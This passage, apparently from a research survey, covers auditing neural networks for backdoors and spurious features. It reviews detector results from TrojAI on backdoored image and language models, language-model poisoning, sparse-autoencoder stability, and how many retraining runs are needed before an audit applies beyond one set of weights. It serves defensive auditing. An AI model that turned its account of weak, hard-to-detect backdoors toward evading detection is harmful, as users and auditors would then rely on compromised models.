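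The team checks that its backdoors work by measuring their success rates, which reach 100%. But even a perfect success rate doesn't show that the network uses every part of the trigger. In one of the examples from Lin and colleagues, the network still gave the wrong answer when only a small part of the trigger remained. BackX also scores heatmaps by the share of the trigger's pixels they highlight, which would penalise an accurate heatmap if the network used only half of the watermark. The logit measure avoids most of this problem because replacing unused pixels doesn't change the network's output.

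### Features the auditor does not suspect

Both benchmarks compute heatmaps on pictures that contain the trigger, but an auditor may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training pictures of one class.

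Before testing any tool, they measured each network's reliance on the planted feature with a "spurious score":

spurious score = P( network predicts class j once the feature is added, given that it did not before ),

where j is the class that had the feature in training. This is close to an attack success rate, but it leaves out inputs that the network already assigned to j. Networks above 0.85 counted as spurious. Networks below 0.1 for every class and all three features counted as normal.

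Comparison with normal networks makes it possible to detect false alarms, which most planted-trigger tests cannot do. The cut-offs exclude every network between 0.1 and 0.85, so the results don't apply to features that a network has only partly learned.

When the auditor knew about the tag and had pictures that contained it, heatmaps from the spurious networks highlighted it, but heatmaps from normal networks often did too. The normal networks' heatmaps scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for similarity to a map showing only the tag, where 1 means identical images. Guided backpropagation, which was best at highlighting the tag in spurious networks, was also among the methods most prone to false alarms. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the auditor knew about it.

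To simulate an auditor who does not suspect the feature, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps of ordinary pictures from spurious and normal networks. If the heatmaps look alike, they give the auditor no reason to worry. The team concludes that the methods could not reliably reveal an unknown feature. For the tag in hand X-rays, however, three of the four methods had similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the team's own rule of thumb. Two normal networks trained with different seeds might differ just as much, but none of the team's measures compares them. Without that comparison, an auditor cannot tell whether an unusual heatmap comes from a spurious feature or from ordinary variation between runs.

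The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team told only some participants about possible spurious features. The table shows median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, not told | Spurious network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, told |
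|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who had not been told about the features did not clearly reject the spurious network with any of the tools. Their median rating fell from 4 to 3 with heatmaps and concept scores, though, so these explanations may have raised some doubt. Among participants who had been told, only TCAV users rejected the network. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user supplies, so it can reveal a hospital tag only if someone thinks to test for one.

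### Detectors tested on unseen networks

TrojAI, the programme whose final report includes the FEUD results, tested software for deciding whether a network has a backdoor. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started it in 2019. The programme's test team trained 19,264 networks, ranging from image classifiers to language models with 9 billion weights, and about half of them had backdoors.

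The team also checked whether the triggers worked. In one set of language models, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. In a set of question-answering models, answers had to score above 0.75 out of 1 on clean inputs, and also on inputs with the trigger, where they were scored against the attacker's chosen answer. The team left another 28,235 networks out of the official sets because they missed the accuracy criteria or were surplus.

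Such thresholds make the tests more valid but exclude weak backdoors. Reese and colleagues argue that an attacker may accept a trigger that works only some of the time, and that the signs used to detect backdoors may be fainter in such networks. Good results on the official sets therefore don't show that a detector would find a backdoor that a network has only partly learned.

Research teams submitted detectors as software, and the test team ran them on networks the developers never had access to. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input change that activates the backdoor, was the most successful approach overall. Detectors based only on statistical irregularities in the weights were much faster, but worked best on small networks and when similar reference networks were available. Methods developed for images often failed on text and needed considerable adaptation.

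False alarms were a major problem, because a clean network that confuses two classes can look as if it has a backdoor. To reduce them, the test team aimed for high accuracy and made the networks as resistant as was practical to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause errors even in clean networks.

The difficulty of detecting backdoors also depended on how the test team trained the networks. In early rounds, every image classifier started from its own random weights, so even the clean networks differed greatly from one another internally. Later, the team added backdoors to networks that were already trained. This changed the weights only a little, which made the backdoors easier to detect, especially from the weights alone. A detector that does well on networks with a common starting point may do worse on networks trained from scratch with different seeds.

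One TrojAI experiment suggests more directly that weak backdoors are harder to detect. It used 40 language models, including some that might not have met the official thresholds. For each trigger, the team trained probes to recognise from a model's activations whether the backdoor was active. The probes' best AUC had a median of 0.993 and a correlation of 0.82 with the trigger's success rate.

Most of that correlation, however, came from a difference in training. Some models had learned to produce the attacker's phrase immediately after the trigger, and others at any later point. The mean AUC was 0.998 in the first group and 0.865 in the second. Within the groups, the correlation with success rate was only 0.48 and −0.20, respectively. The probes also needed examples of the trigger, so the experiment tested whether they could recognise a known backdoor in action rather than discover an unknown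 one.

### Scoring single neurons

An auditor who finds a spurious feature may want to know which parts of the network respond to it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, propose a neuron spurious score for this purpose. For unit i, it is

s(i) = mean over pictures of [ highlighted area inside the spurious region / total highlighted area ],

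where the highlighted area comes from a heatmap for that unit alone. A score of 1 means that the unit responds only to the spurious region.

One test used photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured calibration patch next to them, but none of the malignant ones did. Units in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 had scores ranging from 0 to 0.8. Those near the middle of this range responded to the patch in some pictures and to the lesion in others.

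Le and colleagues inserted patches into the test set's pictures of malignant lesions. The network recognised 57% of malignant lesions without a patch and 37% with one. After the team disconnected all units with scores above 0.7, these figures rose to 59% and 40%. The gap only narrowed from 20 to 19 points, so the network still relied on the patch almost as much as before.

One reason may be that the score measures where a unit responds but not how much it affects the output. A unit could respond only to the patch and barely affect the output, while several units with middling scores produce most of the effect. The score also depends on the heatmap method, Grad-CAM, whose accuracy in locating triggers varied widely across the networks Lin and colleagues tested.

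The network's accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch varied little over five training runs (37 ± 1%), but the units with high scores could still differ from run to run.

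## What an audit of one trained model says about the next one

An audit examines one set of trained weights, but people often want to apply the result to other networks. A company may retrain its classifier every month on the same data and still cite the audit from January. An outside auditor may have tested a replica of a product instead of the product itself. Whether the result carries over depends on what the audit claims:

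- A claim about the weights concerns one trained network, for example "this classifier does not rely on watermarks".
- A claim about the recipe concerns every network that the same data, design and training procedure could produce with a new seed.
- A claim about the data concerns the training set, for example "most heron pictures carry a watermark" or "someone has poisoned these images".

### The evidence each claim needs

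To support a claim about one network's weights, an auditor needs only that network and enough test inputs. The claim is sufficient for people who use the network if the deployed weights are the audited ones, because what another seed would have produced doesn't affect those users. The auditor can confirm the match by comparing checksums of the two files. The claim no longer applies once someone changes the weights. For example, Souly and colleagues almost eliminated a backdoor with further training, and Ravuru and Srivastava tried a repair that damaged three BERT networks to very different degrees.

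A claim about a training recipe needs several networks from independent training runs, because each run is only one sample of what the recipe can produce. A single failure shows that the recipe can fail, and a single pass doesn't rule that out, since it shows only that the recipe can succeed.

Claims about training data should be checked by inspecting the data. Boreiko and colleagues counted 90 watermarked pictures among 1,300 Granny Smith images. That count is the same whichever network someone trains on them, but it doesn't measure how strongly any network relies on the watermark. A network that relies on the watermark gives the auditor a reason to search the data, but the data can contain watermarks even if a network ignores them.

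People also confuse these claims when they trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish methods that study the training recipe, by considering what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained, from methods that study one set of weights, by holding the actual run fixed. The results can differ because examples that come late in a run have more influence on the final network.

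### Underspecified training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why networks from the same training procedure can differ so much. They call a procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The procedure selects networks only by this performance, so its choice among them is arbitrary, and they may behave quite differently on other data.

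They contrast this with cases where a network needs a spurious feature to get the best possible score. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider cancerous, and their judgement may use information missing from the photograph. The most accurate network on such photographs has to use the ink. This fault should appear in every run, so an audit of one network would be a good guide to the next. If the network could do equally well without the spurious feature, its reliance on that feature may change with the seed.

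D'Amour and colleagues retrained networks to find out which kind of fault they were dealing with, and compared them on "stress tests", which probe behaviour that ordinary test scores do not cover. They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another picture collection. The table gives mean accuracy and the standard deviation over runs. ObjectNet contains photographs of ordinary objects in varied positions and settings.

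| Test pictures | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1% | 86.2 ± 0.1% |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4% | 55.5 ± 0.8% |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8% | 46.2 ± 1.9% |
| ImageNet, altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3% | 72.3 ± 0.2% |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2% | 52.0 ± 0.5% |

For ResNet-50, the spread on pixelated pictures is more than twenty times the spread on ordinary ones, but the spread on ObjectNet is only about twice as large. Even on ObjectNet, the networks differ more than their average scores suggest. Two ResNet-50s give different answers on 51% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

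These picture tests measure robustness in general. A test of gender stereotypes comes closer to measuring reliance on one spurious feature. It used five large BERT models, trained from scratch with different seeds and each fine-tuned 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. For doctors, for example, the measure was the rated similarity between a sentence about a walking doctor and the same sentence about a woman, minus the similarity between the doctor sentence and the one about a man. Across professions, the correlation between this difference and the actual share of women ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 among the 100 resulting networks, although they all rated ordinary sentence pairs about equally well. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the correlation with gender statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

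A correlation shows how closely the differences follow the employment statistics, not how large they are, so it is an imperfect measure of reliance. This measure's rank correlation with ordinary performance was only 0.21 in the first task and 0.08 in the second, so picking the network with the best score would hardly affect the stereotypes. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, and D'Amour and colleagues conclude that stress-test results are "statements about individual model checkpoints, and not about architectures or learning algorithms".

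### Which differences between runs are real

Some of the variation between runs comes from chance in which images the test set contains, since equally good networks make different mistakes. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* measured the size of this effect with 60,000 training runs of 64 epochs each on CIFAR-10.

Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points across networks. The study split the test set into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average of all networks by only 0.02 points on the other, so their advantage on the first half was mostly luck.

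The errors on different pictures were also nearly independent. In one pair of pictures, 36.2% of the networks labelled the first correctly and 60.7% labelled the second correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did.

This makes it possible to estimate the real differences. If p(i) is the share of runs that get picture i wrong, and n is the number of test pictures, then

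real variance = n/(n − 1) × [ variance of test accuracy − (1/n²) × Σ p(i)(1 − p(i)) ].

The subtracted term is the variance that independent errors would produce. On CIFAR-10, it corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.145 points, compared with a total of 0.149. The estimated standard deviation of real accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures, is 0.033 points, so real differences make up about 5% of the variance.

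This result agrees with that of D'Amour and colleagues once the kind of test data is taken into account, although the two seem to conflict. The estimated real standard deviation was again tiny on ordinary ImageNet pictures, at 0.034 points, but it was 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern with another method: the spread of their ResNet-50s was compatible with randomly scattered errors on ordinary ImageNet (p = 0.20) but not on ObjectNet (p = 0.002).

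Tests for spurious features and triggers are more like the drawings than the ordinary pictures, because they deliberately break a correlation that holds in the training data. Real differences between runs are therefore likely in the tests that matter for an audit, although nobody has fully explained why these differences appear when the data shift. WaNet's 36-point range almost certainly reflects real differences, because independent errors on 9,000 test images would give a standard deviation of at most 0.53 points.

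Differences between training runs are harder to interpret for small groups of inputs, where accuracy can vary more by chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained a classifier of skin conditions ten times and found that its accuracy varied more between runs on some skin types than it did overall. Random groups of the same size often varied as much as one of these types, which had 437 pictures (p = 0.29), but seldom as much as another, which had 798 (p = 0.03). The second result is still only suggestive, because the team examined four types.

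Predictions on single inputs can vary between training runs even when the average is stable. About half of the networks in the MetaPoison histograms misclassified the same bird, but this was not visible in their ordinary accuracy. An audit that reports a seed component should therefore report it for each feature, class or target that matters, not only for overall accuracy.

### Certified robustness over ten seeds

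Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, applied the split-half test to a different property, local robustness. A network is robust at an input if no change of up to ε per pixel alters its answer. Le and Cao gave a program up to five minutes per input to try to prove this. They trained ten small ResNets to classify MNIST digits and ten to detect frost in pictures of the Martian surface.

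The program tested 100 inputs per network. Le and Cao then split these inputs in half and checked whether networks with more proofs in one half also had more in the other. The table shows all three MNIST settings and three of the six Mars settings.

| Pictures | ε | Mean share proved robust | Standard deviation over seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 98.9% |
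| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 96.6% |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 83.4% |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 31.1% |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 73.3% |

Ordinary accuracy on MNIST had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. Le and Cao see the high MNIST correlations as the better result, because a network that does well on one set of digits will do well on another. That is true for a claim about one network's weights. But the correlations also show that networks trained with the same recipe really differ, so a result for one MNIST network doesn't carry over to the next and can't support a claim about the recipe.

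More of the spread comes from the choice of inputs on the Mars pictures than on MNIST. If the scores from two halves of the inputs have a correlation of r, a standard formula gives 2r/(1 + r) as the share of the full score's variance that comes from real differences between networks. This share is 98% for the lowest MNIST correlation and 47% for the lowest Mars correlation. The Mars figure is very rough, because with only ten networks, the measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8.

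Le and Cao stopped each run when it reached a set accuracy, so some networks may have trained for longer than others, which could explain part of the spread. Robustness to tiny changes also differs from reliance on a spurious feature, but ordinary accuracy barely constrains either one.

### Triggers that carry over

There is also evidence that weaknesses recur from one network to the next. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* used eight downloaded CIFAR-10 networks that nobody had poisoned. It computed four triggers that worked on three of the networks at once, then tried the triggers on the other five. Most had success rates above 70%. The least reliable, a change of style meant to work on every class, still made some networks classify about half of the test pictures as the target class.

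The eight networks had different designs and training procedures but the same training data. The study concludes that the data are an important cause of such triggers, probably because the networks learn similar low-level spurious features. Since the triggers persisted across designs, many would presumably persist across seeds too.

However, the search kept only triggers that worked on three networks together, which favoured shared weaknesses. A trigger from a single network may depend more on that network's particular weights. When the study searched 20 CIFAR-10 networks one by one, it found a patch for each with a success rate of at least 75%, but colour filters were less consistent. The best filter reached 94.4% on one VGG11 network and 29.5% on another. These two networks may have been trained with different procedures, and a search can miss a trigger that exists, so the seed is only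 one possible cause of the difference.

Given these results, a trigger that works on one network is worth trying on the next, and testing it takes only a set of pictures and no training. An auditor who finds no trigger in one network learns much less about the next, because the search may have missed a trigger or the next network may have learned a new one.

### Retraining the tool

Some audits report what happens inside a network, for example that a particular internal feature responds to a trigger. Retraining the network can change such a finding. The finding can also change for the same network, because many audit tools are themselves trained and may give different results from one training run to the next.

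One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, approximates a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, has a single meaning. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. The autoencoders each had 16,384 features and differed only in their starting weights.

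A feature counted as recurring in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature with a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical). On average, features recurred in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Of all features, 52.2% recurred in at least 95% of the others, and 9.8% recurred in at most 5%. Training on ten times as much data lowered that last share only to about 8%.

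Although the individual unstable features changed between autoencoders, as a group they covered much the same region of the activation space in each one, so they were not simply noise. For example, suppose one autoencoder describes a three-dimensional region with three directions at right angles, and another includes the direction equally close to all three. That direction's cosine with each of the three is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it counts as a new feature even though the original three directions describe it completely.

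Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data with known features. Features that shared a two-dimensional plane recurred only about 25% of the time, whereas the others almost always recurred. This shows that sharing a plane can make features unstable, but it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has this cause.

GPT-2 stayed the same throughout, so this variation is measurement error in the tool rather than a difference between trained language models. An auditor can estimate the error by training the tool several times on the audited network. The error may be worst for planted trigger phrases, because they are rare strings and the unstable features tended to be rare and tied to strings. Unstable features were active on fewer tokens (0.18% on average, against 0.44% for stable ones), and 38.9% of their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings, against 11.3%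 for stable ones. The study did not test any trigger phrases.

This check is still needed when a feature has a plausible description. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, could still get high scores for automatic descriptions of their features, but hardly any of those features were stable.

### Retraining the audited network

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) applied an autoencoder trained on one Pythia-70m model to another with a different seed. It reconstructed the second model's activations less accurately than always predicting their average would. McCann then used one batch of activations to fit a rotation between the two models' coordinates. With this rotation, the autoencoder worked nearly as well as on the model it was trained on, which suggests that both models hold similar information in different coordinates.

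The result needs independent confirmation because two of its findings are hard to reconcile. McCann reports that the rotations look completely random, but also that autoencoders trained separately on the two networks have closely matching directions, with an average best cosine above 0.9. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and its randomly rotated copy is typically about 0.04.

McCann also tested a more practical kind of transfer, using very small language models trained on sequences of brackets. After aligning two networks as well as possible, he used one to predict how much removing each component would hurt the other. The correlations between predicted and actual effects were 0.52 to 0.69, well short of the 0.99 he had set as his standard. Even in this very simple case, the importance of components in one network only moderately predicted their importance in another.

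Part of the difficulty is deciding what it means for two networks to contain the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which their components may correspond:

- Function: they do the same job.
- Position: they are in similar places, such as the middle layers.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
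- Relation: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they occupy similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

Trott regards the same function as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. The other correspondences add support but are not necessary.

Trott tested the scheme on attention heads, the components of a language model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on at each step. Some heads draw mainly on the token just before the current one. Trott tracked these heads through the training of four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds each. They appeared at about the same time in every run, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but often in different places. In the smallest model, for example, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Trott identified the heads by which tokens they draw on and did not test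 their effect on the model's answers, so the study covers their development and position better than their function.

An audit should state its internal findings in a form that others can test on another network. For example, an auditor can test on any network whether removing the units that respond most to the trigger stops the backdoor. A finding that unit 310 carries the trigger will probably not hold after retraining, because the numbering of units is arbitrary.

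### How many runs are enough

Suppose an auditor trains n networks independently, applies the same test to each, and all of them pass. If the recipe fails with probability q per run, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which this chance drops to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all passing | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
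| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single pass rules out only recipes that fail more than 95% of the time. Even if all five runs agreed, the five seeds that Tajalli and colleagues used for each attack would still allow a failure rate of up to 45%. These bounds assume that the auditor fixed the test in advance and counted every run. Leaving out a run because it "went wrong" would make them meaningless.

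A single failure is about as informative as a single pass. If the first network fails, the 95% lower confidence bound on the failure rate is 5%. This suggests that the fault is not very rare, but most runs could still be free of it.

An audit can need fewer training runs if it measures how strongly each network relies on a feature instead of only recording whether the network passes. In an invented example, an auditor accepts a log-odds shift of up to 2.0, and five networks have a mean shift of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If shifts are normally distributed across runs, the upper limit for 95% of all runs, with 95% confidence, is 4.2 standard deviations above the mean according to standard tables. This limit is 1.34, which is below 2.0. With only the count of five passes, the auditor could not rule out a failure rate of 45% at the same confidence.

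This result depends mostly on the assumption of a normal distribution, which can be badly wrong. WaNet had three strong runs and two weak ones, which looks more like two separate outcomes than one bell curve. If all five runs had come from the stronger group, the standard deviation would have been small and there would have been no sign of the weaker group.

### Why more inputs do not replace more runs

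A larger test set barely reduced the variation between seeds in the speech recognition runs by Ginjala and colleagues, because it only makes the measurement of each network more precise. If R networks each face N fresh test inputs, the squared standard error of the average result is approximately

(run variance)/R + (input variance)/(R × N).

Suppose the true success rate of a trigger has a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, and results on single inputs have a standard deviation of 50 points. Testing one network on 10,000 inputs gives a standard error of 10.01 points, and testing it on a million inputs reduces that only to 10.00. Testing five networks on 2,000 inputs each takes the same total number of tests as the first option and gives a standard error of 4.5 points.

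Testing more classes in the same network has a similar limit. The classes share starting weights and data order, so ten classes that pass are not ten independent runs. If classes tend to fail together, the other nine passes add almost no evidence to the first. If they fail independently, ten passes give some evidence about the average failure rate across classes, but each class has still had only one run, and any particular class could fail in most other runs.

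D'Amour and colleagues compared 100 BERT networks on a range of language stress tests and found mostly weak correlations between the results of different tests. A network that resisted one shortcut was not much more likely than the others to resist another.

### Cheaper substitutes

Training a small image classifier 59 times is affordable, and the MetaPoison experiments used 1,800 runs. For a large language model, even a second training run may cost too much, so auditors have to look for partial substitutes for repeated runs.

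One option is to retrain a smaller replica many times. This works best when the behaviour changes little with model size. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, for example, the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor changed little with size. But size can also change how much runs vary, as it did for the two sizes of BERT that learned to recognise paraphrases. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work in which half-trained versions of a model were better predictors of what it would memorise than smaller, fully trained models were. Those saved versions require no extra training, but they all come from one run, so they can't be used to tell what would happen with another seed.

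Repeating only the fine-tuning also takes much less compute than repeating the whole training. D'Amour and colleagues varied the seed at both stages in their BERT experiments, so their results can be used to estimate how much variation this misses. They report a statistic F that compares the variance between the five initial training runs with the variance among the 20 fine-tunings of each. The underlying variance from initial training is approximately (F − 1)/20 times that from fine-tuning.

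For gender stereotypes in sentence similarity, F is 9.66, so the ratio is 0.43 and the initial training accounts for about 30% of the variance. By the same calculation, it accounts for 26% in the pronoun task, 16% on HANS and 55% on one test with spelling errors. Fine-tuning a single BERT model repeatedly would not reveal this variation. The estimates are rough because they come from only five initial trainings.

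If every future version of a product will start from the same pretrained model, an auditor can treat that model as fixed, and repeated fine-tuning covers all the remaining variation. But it doesn't cover the variation that pretraining adds if the developer plans to train a new base model.

What a developer finds by inspecting the data doesn't depend on the training seed. If a watermark appears on one class, the developer can remove it or spread it evenly over the classes, which weakens the shortcut for every later run. Poison is harder to exclude this way. Anders and colleagues tried an outlier test, but it did little better than chance at finding patched pictures with correct labels. Poison can also be a small part of the data, since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model with 13 billion weights.

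It is often most practical to test each new network rather than make a claim about the training recipe. Most audit tests require far fewer resources than a training run, so a developer can save the stress tests, the suspected features and any triggers found so far, and apply them to each new network before release. This gives the developer direct evidence about each network, and over time the results will cover the series of independent runs needed to support a claim about the recipe.
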